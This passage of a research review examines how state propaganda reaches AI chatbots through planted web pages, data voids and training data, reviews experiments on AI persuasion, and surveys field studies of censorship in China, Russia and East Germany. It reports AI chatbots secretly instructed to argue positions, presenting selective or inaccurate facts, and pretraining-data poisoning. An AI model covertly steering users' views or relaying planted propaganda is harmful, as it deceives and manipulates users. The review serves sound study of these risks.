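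*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study from later in 2025, disputed NewsGuard's result. It criticised the company for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones, and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim to warn against it. The study's own test, run from Britain and Switzerland, put 13 questions to four chatbots several times each. Only 21 of 416 answers supported a false claim, and 34 linked to a Pravda site. Nearly all the links came in response to very specific questions, such as ones about supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. The study attributes this to data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources have hardly covered, so that a search finds only the propaganda.

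Both explanations can be true. A propagandist who invents a story about an Armenian laboratory creates both the data void and the page that fills it, since no newspaper has covered the invented event. The study acknowledges that people can create such gaps artificially. Its results are evidence against the idea that Pravda had changed chatbots' answers in general, but they are weaker evidence about the network's intentions or its effect on answers about narrow subjects. Its thirteen questions are also too few to represent Russian propaganda as a whole.

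Larger tests followed in 2026. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), chose claims with little or no mainstream coverage. *LLM grooming, measured*, which Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) wrote for a NATO-accredited centre in Riga, studied 18,263 answers about Latvia's parliamentary election. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) used software to write 6,000 questions from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, and collected almost 90,000 answers from five models.

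| Study | Questions | What the researchers counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | False claims from the Pravda network | Repeated the claim | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | Broad and obscure Kremlin claims | Supported the claim | 5% |
| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeated the claim, with or without a warning | About 70% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | The Latvian election | Cited a source that a hostile state owns or influences | 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English, 4.0% in Latvian |
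| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin narratives about Ukraine | Agreed with the narrative | Under 10% |

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from which questions the researchers asked and what they counted. GDI asked Claude and Mistral whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, a claim that only Russian state-aligned sites had reported. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it could not find independent confirmation. Mistral gave four kinds of answer in eight attempts, from saying there was no evidence to stating the capture as fact. Across GDI's questions, Mistral presented a claim as true in about a third of answers and Claude in about a fifth.

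Greene and Shapiro's figure is a better guide to what most people would see. They found even less agreement with the Kremlin on ordinary questions about Ukraine, and more than half of the answers that gave the Kremlin's view also cast doubt on it. But an average can hide problems on particular subjects. Euronews (2026) describes tests by the British think tank Demos in which five models presented lurid claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation as legitimate parts of a debate.

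The Latvian results are harder to explain by a shortage of reliable coverage. Hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects, and their share did not rise before the vote. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of these citations, while most were to Russian state media and institutions that operate openly. In a comparison with Sweden's 2026 election, 20.9% of answers in Russian cited hostile-state sources. The researchers conclude that the main cause is how the assistants choose sources in Russian. The answers were generally factual, so false claims are a smaller danger than Russian-speaking voters learning to treat Moscow's media as ordinary references. A government that dominates the media in a language can reach speakers of that language abroad in this way.

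### Did the text come from training or from search?

Most of these tests let the chatbot search the web, so its answer can draw on a Pravda page published the same day. The tests therefore cannot show that propaganda entered a model through training. In Gazzetta's audit of answers about Iran, seven models gave nearly the same results once they all received the same search results, which suggests that search can matter more than differences between models.

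A benchmark from the Institute of the Estonian Language tests whether AI models reject Russian propaganda with search switched off, so that they can't draw on live web pages. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that the benchmark put 75 questions in three languages to 60 models. Claude models scored highest, and Mistral's were in the bottom third. Another Claude model graded the answers, which could favour Claude models, although human experts checked its grading. A low score could come from weak post-training or from ordinary Russian news in the training data as easily as from planted pages.

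Planting text in training data remains a realistic risk. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that some planted web text survives developers' data cleaning. But no public test has shown that the Pravda network changed what a commercial model learned in pretraining. There is considerably stronger evidence that China's ordinary state media has influenced models unintentionally.

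### Labelling, choosing and comparing sources

A chatbot that links to a state broadcaster could add the label "Russian state media" beside the link. This would be easy, but the Latvian study found that assistants rarely do it. Readers could still judge the source for themselves, which matters because a state news agency is often the right place to find out what a government has announced.

Labels work less well when other sites copy the text. Only 12% of the matching documents in CulturaX came from known government or news sites, so a list of such sites would have missed the rest. *SWARM* (2026) is a set of more than 2,000 web pages that people checked for Russian propaganda narratives in nine languages. Similarly, only 15% of those pages came from sites on a propaganda blocklist, so someone had to read the others to judge them. Labels on links also don't affect pretraining, in which a model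 usually learns from text without a reliable record of who published it.

Developers can instead remove state text before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual European model whose developers excluded sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and also filtered Russian-language text by topic. They believe nobody had done this before in training an LLM. Excluding known propaganda sites removes little useful information. Filtering by topic is riskier, because it could also remove reports by independent Russian journalists on the subjects the Kremlin lies about most.

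Removing duplicates is not enough, since millions of pages with official passages remained in CulturaX after deduplication. Blocking sites from search also has limits. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers that drew on those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. But about as many answers agreed with the Kremlin's claims as without the list, perhaps because other pages contained the same claims. The test was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

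Filtering also gives power to whoever draws up the list of excluded sources. China's data standard already makes companies reject entire sources over banned political content, and Ball and Hackemann warn that filtering a public dataset can affect other developers' models without their knowledge. European governments have better reasons for sanctioning RT and Sputnik, but a developer who automatically drops every outlet that a government sanctions lets that government choose part of the training data. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) cites a Reporters Without Borders finding that most chatbots still give users access to sanctioned Russian outlets. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the chatbots repeat the outlets' claims or let readers examine them. A developer can reduce the risk of abuse by publishing its list and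 its reasons for each exclusion.

Adding text avoids some of these problems. A developer could pay for the archives of independent newspapers and exiled journalists, or give their articles more weight in training. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* also recommends more support for journalism on neglected subjects. This would help most in small languages, where a few thousand good articles could noticeably change the training mixture, but companies have the least to gain from paying for articles in those languages.

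Comparing a model's answers across languages can reveal where its training data is slanted. Before releasing a model, a developer could ask it about each country's leaders in the national language and several others, then have people who know the country examine the largest differences. But this test will miss a model that repeats a government's position in every language, as it nearly missed DeepSeek V4 Pro. Waight and colleagues also warn that companies could remove the differences by secretly translating every question into English, which would hide the influence on the model without removing it. It would also replace the slant of Chinese text with whatever slant English text has.

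When a chatbot gives conflicting answers in two languages, someone has to check the evidence. A bilingual user can ask the question in both languages and read the sources behind each answer. For people who read only Turkmen, the chatbot would have to compare the sources itself and tell them, in Turkmen, that sources in other languages disagree.

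## Experiments on whether AI answers change what people believe

A slanted answer matters only if it changes what its readers think. Kunievsky assumed in his model of elites that persuasion works for anyone who pays enough. Researchers have tested AI persuasion on tens of thousands of people, nearly all in Britain and the United States. A single conversation in an online experiment can change a political opinion substantially, but a chatbot that argued covertly during eight weeks of ordinary use barely changed opinions.

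### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In the largest test, described in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked 76,977 adults in the UK to rate a policy statement from 0 to 100, talk with one of 19 language models, and rate the statement again. The models were instructed to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Averaged across versions of the test, they moved people 9.4 points towards the model's position, compared with a control group. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive.

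The researchers also measured what made a model more persuasive. The gains below come from different comparisons and cannot simply be added together.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, probably of the same size | 3.5 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive of 12 or more draft replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
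| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 |

A government would not need a leading AI company to benefit from software that picks the best draft of an AI's answer. The software raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Officials would still need a record of which conversations had changed people's minds, because the researchers trained the software on 56,283 conversations.

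The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and many of these were wrong. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, which moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, about 30% of claims were inaccurate. The errors do not seem to have caused the persuasion, because a model told to make up information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A state could therefore persuade people effectively with true facts that all favour one side, and fact-checkers would find little to correct.

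### AI against debating champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with competitive debaters and professional persuaders. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people in the UK, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the issues, prepared in advance and could win cash prizes.

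| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI was more persuasive mainly because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. People were also poor judges of accuracy, since whether they felt the other side had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims in the conversation.

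The advantage also held when small amounts of real money were involved. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about another topic, talking to AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

However, most of the effect on opinions faded. In the 2025 study, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When the researchers followed up with participants in the later experiments five to ten months afterward, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders, or any effect on donations.

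AI's persuasive advantage over humans also depends on which human method it is compared with. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with campaign videos lasting 30 to 60 seconds. Among 5,267 people, the chatbot was no more persuasive than the videos on immigration, transgender rights or the minimum wage. A government that already runs the television channels may therefore gain less from chatbots than the contests with debaters suggest.

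### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a political issue. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose what to talk about. They built a chatbot with features such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 people entered one of three groups at random for another eight weeks:

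- 1,422 used a version with a secret instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone;
- 1,106 used the ordinary version;
- 632 also used the ordinary version, then had one conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

The researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to mention basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. They chose this subject because few Americans have firm views on it and it relates to everyday questions about jobs and money. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

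The table gives the shift towards the chatbot's side. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for paying every adult $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero. On the $1,500 question, the data are consistent with anything from a 1.6-percentage-point shift in the wrong direction to a 3.7-point shift in the right direction.

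Part of the explanation is that many people in the covert group never received the message, since only 60% ever had a conversation that mentioned basic income. After five weeks the figure was a third, so the researchers added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money on the home page. They estimate that reaching 60% without these changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

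Low exposure cannot explain the whole gap. The secret instruction raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people it reached. If low exposure were the only cause, that figure would have been close to 0.36. So limited reach roughly halved the effect, and something else reduced it by another factor of five.

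The most likely cause is that a passing remark persuades much less than a discussion. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The two models behind the chatbot could persuade more than this. In a separate test, one direct conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5.

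Secrecy was not the main obstacle to persuasion either. During the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot and secretly told it to be positive about the subject with some and balanced with the rest. The positive version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. That is five times the effect of the covert argument about basic income, and the clearest difference is that the researchers chose the topic for the social media discussions.

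Some users noticed the covert argument. They were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot felt biased or was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. But they trusted it about as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages.

### Search summaries, writing tools and missing facts

A state might influence people through its chatbot's answers to their own questions, without the chatbot bringing up politics. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on debated health issues. The results came with an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or no summary. The summaries shifted attitudes toward their slant by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries of harms also affected what people intended to do and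 which policies they supported.

That is about seven times the effect of the covert chatbot, though the two studies covered different issues and used different measures, and Xu and colleagues took theirs right after people saw the page. Summaries changed attitudes more at the top of the page than in the middle. Summaries of benefits had the largest effect on people who trusted AI or knew little about the issue, as many people do when they look up an unfamiliar subject.

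Tone may also matter. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), an experiment with 304 people, found that detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. The study was small, but it suggests that a chatbot reciting slogans would be much less persuasive than it could be.

AI writing tools can change people's opinions even when they are not looking for information. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that favoured one side, and it shifted both their writing and the opinions they reported afterwards towards that side.

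*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* extended this to 2,582 people and subjects such as the death penalty. If someone typed "In my view", the assistant might suggest finishing the sentence with an argument that the death penalty is unconstitutional. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw biased suggestions, including those who accepted none of them, ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

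*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. People who write with an AI assistant put less effort into recalling their own ideas and more into judging the assistant's. Even someone who rejects a suggested sentence has spent time thinking about the subject as the assistant framed it. Waight and colleagues found that many political requests to ChatGPT are for a piece of writing, so this influence could reach people who never ask a chatbot for its opinion.

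These experiments tested the effects of what an AI system adds to an answer. No published experiment seems to isolate the effects of what it leaves out, although Qiu and colleagues found that DeepSeek dropped sensitive content much more often than it openly refused to answer. Xu's summaries come closest, since a text that stresses benefits includes less about harms, but the summaries were also one-sided arguments. An experiment on omission could give one group a full answer about a protest, a second group the same answer without any mention of the deaths, and a third group a refusal. Researchers could then ask what people knew about the protest and offer them a link to read more.

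Standard persuasion experiments could miss the effect of omission because they measure how far people move from an opinion they already hold. If an AI answer leaves out a massacre that a reader has never heard of, the reader has no opinion about it to change. The experiment would find no effect, even though the omission had kept the reader from learning about the massacre.

### What the experiments imply for a government

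Nobody has run an experiment in which a government controls a population's AI systems for years, so applying these results to a state requires inference. The field experiment is good evidence that one secret instruction on one subject would do little in an open society, but a state could do several things that the researchers could not.

A government could influence which topics people ask a chatbot about. Velez and colleagues used a news story and some suggested questions to nearly double the number of people reached in three weeks. A government that controls schools and feeds could assign pupils an essay on a border dispute and put stories about the dispute in every feed on the same day. Pupils would then go to the chatbot with the subject in mind, as participants did in the social media test.

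A government could also block other sources of information. The American voters could still read newspapers and use other chatbots. A company that annoys its users risks losing them to a rival, but a state that allows only chatbots with the same slant does not face that risk. Censorship would also make persuasion last longer if people return to their old views because they hear the other side again, but it would make little difference if they simply forget the arguments. The follow-up surveys cannot distinguish between these explanations.

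The weekly surveys gave no clear sign that the covert effect was growing, which weakens the argument that a state could gain more influence by repeating its message for years and on hundreds of subjects. People whose earlier conversations offered more chances to bring up basic income heard more of the arguments but were no more persuaded. Eight weeks is too short to rule out a slow effect, especially on children who are learning about a subject for the first time. But repetition might only make up for what people forget.

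A state's chatbot may also change people's beliefs less than the researchers' chatbot. People seldom ask AI about politics. In one week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. The people who do ask tend to be the most politically engaged, and their opinions are usually the hardest to change. If a state pushed harder to reach everyone else, its slant would be easier to notice.

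Citizens may also distrust an official source. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned some of their 3,208 American participants that AI can have instructions to persuade and may present facts selectively. The warning cut the change in opinion by about half. Telling people which side the AI would argue for gave no clear extra protection. But in the writing experiments, a disclaimer did not help. People may be less guarded when a tool is helping them than when it is arguing with them, or the results may differ because the warnings were worded differently.

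Knowing where a chatbot comes from may not be enough to make people resist it. *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) reports an experiment in which 403 Americans debated a chatbot introduced as either American or Chinese, though it was always GPT-4o. Before the conversation, people trusted the intentions of the supposedly Chinese chatbot less, but it changed their minds just as much. The test was small, the topics were government surveillance and social media, and the label named a Chinese company, not the Chinese government. People might have been more wary of an answer about Taiwan.

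Americans' views of a foreign chatbot are also a poor guide to how people judge their own government's chatbot. Experiments from authoritarian countries are very scarce. *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts* cites a 2024 experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which Chinese government chatbots made citizens more willing to deal with the state online. That experiment did not test whether slanted answers changed citizens' beliefs. Experiments that lifted internet censorship come closer to testing this, but they changed people's access to news, not the answers an AI system gave them.

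A graduate student interviewed for *Which AI do you trust?*, a Melbourne Asia Review study of Chinese users, preferred DeepSeek because it kept personal data in China, but used ChatGPT to complain about university so that the Chinese government would not find out. The student chose between chatbots based on who might see the conversations, but someone can fear surveillance by a domestic chatbot and still believe what it says about history.

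## What field studies show about censorship, knowledge and dissent

The best evidence on how controlling sources affects a population comes from older media. Researchers could compare people who had access to an independent channel or a blocked website with others in the same country who did not.

By controlling sources, governments can affect what people know, whether they know that others share their doubts, and whether officials learn of failures. The evidence for the first effect is by far the strongest.

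### Free access to the internet in Beijing

Chinese internet users can get round the Great Firewall with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through a computer abroad. For *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) gave university students in Beijing free VPN access and followed them for 18 months.

In November 2015 they recruited 1,807 undergraduates, most of them at one of the best and most liberal universities in China. They set aside the 331 who already used a VPN or similar tool. A random two-thirds of the rest received a subscription to a fast service that normally cost $25 a month. A random two-thirds also received four months of encouragement to read foreign news, with newsletters about blocked news sites in the first two months and four quizzes in the next two. The quizzes paid $2.50 for each correct answer, and the answers were on the front page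 of the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*.

Free access alone had almost no effect. Only 53% of the students who received the service activated it, despite six reminders. By contrast, 86% of those who won a subscription to a Chinese video site activated it within a week. Fewer than 5% of the free service's active users regularly read foreign news.

The newsletters did not get students reading either, but the paid quizzes did. Students with both access and encouragement spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on *The New York Times* while the quizzes were running, and most of the increase lasted after the payments stopped. They read far more when there was news Chinese media could not report. In the week of the Panama Papers, a leak of records on offshore companies, including some linked to relatives of Chinese leaders, their reading time was 157% above average.

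By the last survey, which 1,372 students completed in April 2017, those with access and encouragement differed from the others in what they knew, believed and planned to do.

| Outcome | Students with access and encouragement, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Correct answers to seven questions about censored news | 0.9 more |
| Awareness of protests in Greater China, such as Hong Kong's in 2014 | 42% higher |
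| Forecast of China's economic growth in 2017 | 5.9%, against 6.8% |
| Trust in the central government, from 0 to 10 | 1.6 points lower |
| Satisfaction with the government's economic performance, from 0 to 10 | 1.3 points lower |
| Planning to apply to graduate schools abroad | About 35%, against 21% |

These averages include students who ignored the offer. Fewer than half of the encouraged group regularly read foreign news, so the effect on actual readers was about twice as large. The encouraged students knew more only about events that Chinese media had not covered. Hardly any students said they had heard of the "Tomorrow Revolution", a protest the researchers had invented, which suggests that the encouraged students were not just claiming to know more.

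The students encouraged to read uncensored news did worse on average, however, at predicting where the Shanghai stock index would end 2017. Accurate forecasts earned a bonus. The encouraged students' average guess was about 3,046, while the others, who had read only censored news, averaged about 3,363. The index closed at 3,307.

Changes in opinion did not lead to open dissent. The encouraged students discussed politics somewhat more often, but they were no more likely to report joining a protest. Few people in Beijing had a chance to join a protest, and fewer than 5% of the students had ever taken part in one.

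### Why so few students looked

More than 99% of the students knew about internet censorship at the start, and the free VPN gave them an easy way round it, but they still didn't think foreign news was worth the trouble. Chen and Yang conclude that Chinese censorship works by keeping demand for uncensored information low as well as by cutting off the supply.

Fear does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Students knew that the VPN service logged their visits, yet 77% of the men and 62% of the women used it to view pornography at least once. Reading about politics could feel riskier, but the encouraged students kept reading sensitive news for more than a year.

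The surveys suggest that students had underestimated what they would learn. After spending time reading *The New York Times*, encouraged students gave higher ratings to how much a foreign outlet would add to a story they had already read in a Chinese one. The control group's ratings barely moved. The encouraged students also became willing to pay 34% more for a VPN, and 23% of them paid to renew the service when the free subscription ended. Some were presumably paying for Google or entertainment, since students who had never read foreign news also renewed. Chen and Yang cannot rule out that students also kept reading out of habit.

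In the experiment, newsletters told students where to look, but the students did not go until someone paid them to. Yang told the American Economic Association that "We need to tell people where to look," but this result suggests that doing so is not enough.

The results come from elite students in 2015–17, who were probably more curious and better at using technology than most Chinese people. But many were already well informed, so they had less to learn. The gains in knowledge were largest among students from poorer, rural or less educated families. The effect on the wider population could therefore be smaller or larger.

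### What students learned from their roommates

A government might not need to worry about a few VPN users if they keep what they read to themselves. Chen and Yang tested whether students passed on what they read to their roommates. The students lived four to a dormitory room and probably could not choose their roommates, so the study could compare students without access who lived with someone given access and encouragement with those who did not.

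Across 11 sensitive news events, having a roommate who read foreign news and knew about an event made a student 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Bigger stories, such as the Panama Papers, spread further. Among students with no roommate in the encouraged group, 56% answered the Panama Papers question correctly, compared with 78% of those with one such roommate.

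The researchers then used these figures to simulate the whole student body. They estimated that 65% of students would answer the Panama Papers question correctly under existing conditions, 68% if everyone had free access, and 98% if everyone also received the encouragement. The question had only two answers to choose from, so many of the correct ones were guesses. If every student who did not know the answer guessed at random, about 30%, 36% and 96% would actually know it. The simulation assumes that the government would not respond, but it probably would if a whole university began reading *The New York Times*.

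News spread slowly partly because people cannot ask about an event they have never heard of, so someone who knows about it has to bring it up. Chen and Yang found that the newly informed students overestimated how much their peers knew, which gave them less reason to mention the news. People who had never used a VPN did not expect VPN users to know any more than they did. About three-quarters of existing users had a roommate who also used a VPN, so much of what they said reached people who could already read it themselves.

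Protest depends on whether people know that others share their doubts. We can learn less about this from the experiment, because the researchers asked students what they thought their peers knew about the news, not how they thought their peers felt about the government. The students were fairly open with the researchers. In the first survey, 68.9% denied that they completely trusted the central government when asked directly. Another group saw that statement in a list and reported only how many of the items they agreed with, so nobody could tell what any one person thought of the government. This method gave almost the same estimate, 69.7%. Preference falsification in the anonymous survey was therefore small, but the same students might have been much more careful in a lecture hall.

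### When a block sends people over the wall

Low demand for uncensored information protects a censor only while people have no other reason to get a VPN. On 29 September 2014, three days after large protests began in Hong Kong, China suddenly blocked Instagram. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) tracked what Instagram users did next. The study used location-tagged posts, since anyone posting from mainland China after the block must have used a VPN or a similar tool.

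The block cut the number of people in Hobbs and Roberts's sample who posted each day from 6,368 to 3,376. The remaining 53% found a way round it. The researchers estimate very roughly that 8 to 16 million people did so. One VPN app rose overnight from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China to the sixth.

Someone who gets a VPN to reach one blocked site can reach all the others too. New Twitter accounts from mainland China rose by more than 600% on the day of the block. The new users mostly followed entertainers and athletes, but by their second day they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also jumped, including those on the 1989 massacre and on past leaders. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect, in which people found forbidden information while trying to keep a habit, rather than coming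 to want it because it was forbidden.

Twitter use jumped on the day Instagram was blocked, not when the protests began, and it did not rise in Hong Kong, where Instagram still worked. This suggests that the block, rather than the protests alone, drew people to Twitter. The Wikipedia evidence is weaker because its page counts are not broken down by readers' country.

Some of the effect lasted. Among Twitter users who discussed the death of the dissident Liu Xiaobo in July 2017, about three times as many had joined in the week of the Instagram block as in a typical week before it. Total sign-ups had risen even more that week, so users who joined then were less likely than usual to become politically active.

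Hobbs and Roberts expect a gateway effect when a block is sudden, the lost service is hard to replace and evasion is unlikely to be punished. A careful censor can avoid the first two conditions. China slowed Google for years before blocking it completely in 2014, which gave users time to move to Chinese alternatives. China also made VPNs harder to use in the months after the Instagram block, though the researchers cannot show that the block was the reason.

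A crisis can have a similar effect even when the government blocks nothing new. *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) found that the number of people posting on Twitter in Chinese from mainland China rose by as much as 40% after the Wuhan lockdown of January 2020, then settled about 10% above its earlier level. In Hubei, the province around Wuhan, the number doubled and was still at that level a month later. The researchers estimate that 320,000 people joined Twitter because of the crisis, a tiny share of China's internet users.

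These people also read about topics other than the virus. Views of Wikipedia pages that China had once blocked individually rose 15% more than views of Chinese-language Wikipedia as a whole, and views of pages about past leaders rose 42% more. To check whether lockdowns make everyone curious about history, Chang and colleagues looked at Wikipedia in Italian, German, Russian and Persian, and did not find the same broad and sustained rise. In Persian, views of pages that Iran used to block rose less than views of the rest of the site. Crises seem to lead people to read about censored history mainly where the censorship is still in place.

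Greater access did not clearly weaken the government. Surveys from the same period found rising support for the Communist Party, perhaps because people approved of its response to the virus, though some respondents may have hidden their real opinions. Foreign news sites also carried a lot of bad news about the United States, which could have made China look better by comparison. Chang and colleagues measured what people looked up and whom they followed, and say the effect on public opinion is unknown.

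### Independent television in Russia and East Germany

Before the internet, access to an independent channel often depended on living within range of a transmitter. Two studies used this to measure the effect of television, and their results seem to conflict.

During Russia's parliamentary election of December 1999, NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and about three-quarters of the population could receive it. Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011), in *Media and Political Persuasion*, compared voting in otherwise similar places with and without its signal. Access to NTV cut the vote for the pro-government party by 8.9 percentage points and raised the combined vote for the main opposition parties by 6.3 points. Existing dislike of the government in the places NTV reached probably doesn't explain these effects, because the channel's coverage depended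 largely on transmitters that the Soviet Union had built for another channel, and places that later received NTV had not voted differently in 1995.

NTV's owner had political interests, and the channel openly favoured the opposition, so the study measures the effect of a rival source rather than of neutral reporting. A state-controlled company took over NTV in 2001.

Chen and Yang compare their results with those of other studies using a persuasion rate, which is the share of people who did not already hold a view but adopted it because of what they saw. Their median rate was about 45%. They cite a rate of 65% for messages on Russian television opposing the pro-government party, while an American study of Fox News found 3–8%. The studies measured different things, but the figures suggest that one independent source has more influence where the state controls most of the others.

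In East Germany, by contrast, young people who could watch West German television were more satisfied with life in their country and supported its regime more than those who couldn't. West German television reached most of the country, but the signal was too weak around Dresden, which lies in a valley far from the border. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) used formerly secret surveys to compare the two groups.

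This comparison works only if Dresden was otherwise much like the rest of the country. People might also have hidden their opinions from a survey run by the state. Kern and Hainmueller therefore looked at applications to leave the country, which were a better sign of discontent because they were risky to make. These applications were more common in the region that could not receive Western television.

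Their explanation is that East Germans watched Western television mainly for entertainment, which made life under the regime more bearable. NTV, by contrast, gave Russian voters political news just before an election. Chen and Yang's students used free access much as East Germans used Western television, until the quizzes led them to read a newspaper. Whether an open channel produces dissent depends a great deal on what people use it for. The East German regime still collapsed within about a year of the last surveys, despite the viewers' satisfaction.

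Entertainment can also lead people to the state's message. According to research cited by Talgatova, government-controlled Russian news sites drew visitors with celebrity gossip and other harmless pages between 2013 and 2015, and some of those visitors went on to the political coverage.

### A doctor's warning in Wuhan

These studies measured what the public learned, but what officials fail to learn is harder to measure because unspoken warnings leave no record. One case from the start of the pandemic is well documented.

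On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, told former classmates in a private WeChat group that patients at his hospital had an illness resembling SARS, a coronavirus disease that had killed hundreds in 2003. Police reprimanded him a few days later for spreading false information. On 20 January the government first acknowledged that the new illness was spreading from person to person. *Limited Early Warnings and Public Attention to Coronavirus Disease 2019 in China* examined posts by a random sample of Weibo users and found little sign that they were paying attention to the outbreak before then. Li caught the illness and died in early February. Eleven per cent of the sample's posts about the outbreak in January and February appeared around the day of his death.

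The case is good evidence that the police punished an accurate warning, but it does not show that this kept national leaders ignorant. Wuhan officials had publicly confirmed dozens of cases of an unusual pneumonia on 31 December, and Li was writing to other doctors, not to the health ministry. The reprimand probably did more harm by giving doctors at other hospitals a reason to say nothing if they noticed staff falling ill. Officials needed that kind of evidence to tell whether the virus was spreading between people. Chang and colleagues also note that officials in Wuhan delayed the first reports.

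In March 2020, after a national investigation, the Wuhan police withdrew the reprimand and apologised to Li's family, but the apology came too late to help with the outbreak. The case is an example of the ruler's dilemma. Central and local officials can want different things from censorship, and here the local police had wanted to prevent panic while the central government needed to know how fast the disease was spreading.

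### What carries over to AI assistants

An AI assistant whose answers look complete could further lower demand for other sources. Some data support part of this argument. The Beijing students seldom used free sources that they thought would add little, and Lieb found that people click through to websites less often when they see an AI summary, though this may be because the summary gave them a good answer. No study seems to have tested whether using a state-influenced assistant makes people less interested in uncensored news.

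A visible refusal could have the opposite effect by alerting users that something is missing. The Beijing experiment offers a little evidence for this. When some students in it realised in April 2016 that China had blocked *The Economist* over its coverage of the country's leaders, they spent significantly more time reading it. But they already had a VPN. Most of the other evidence suggests that awareness is not enough, since nearly all the students knew about censorship and few did anything about it. A refusal is therefore likely to matter most to people who can already reach another source easily.

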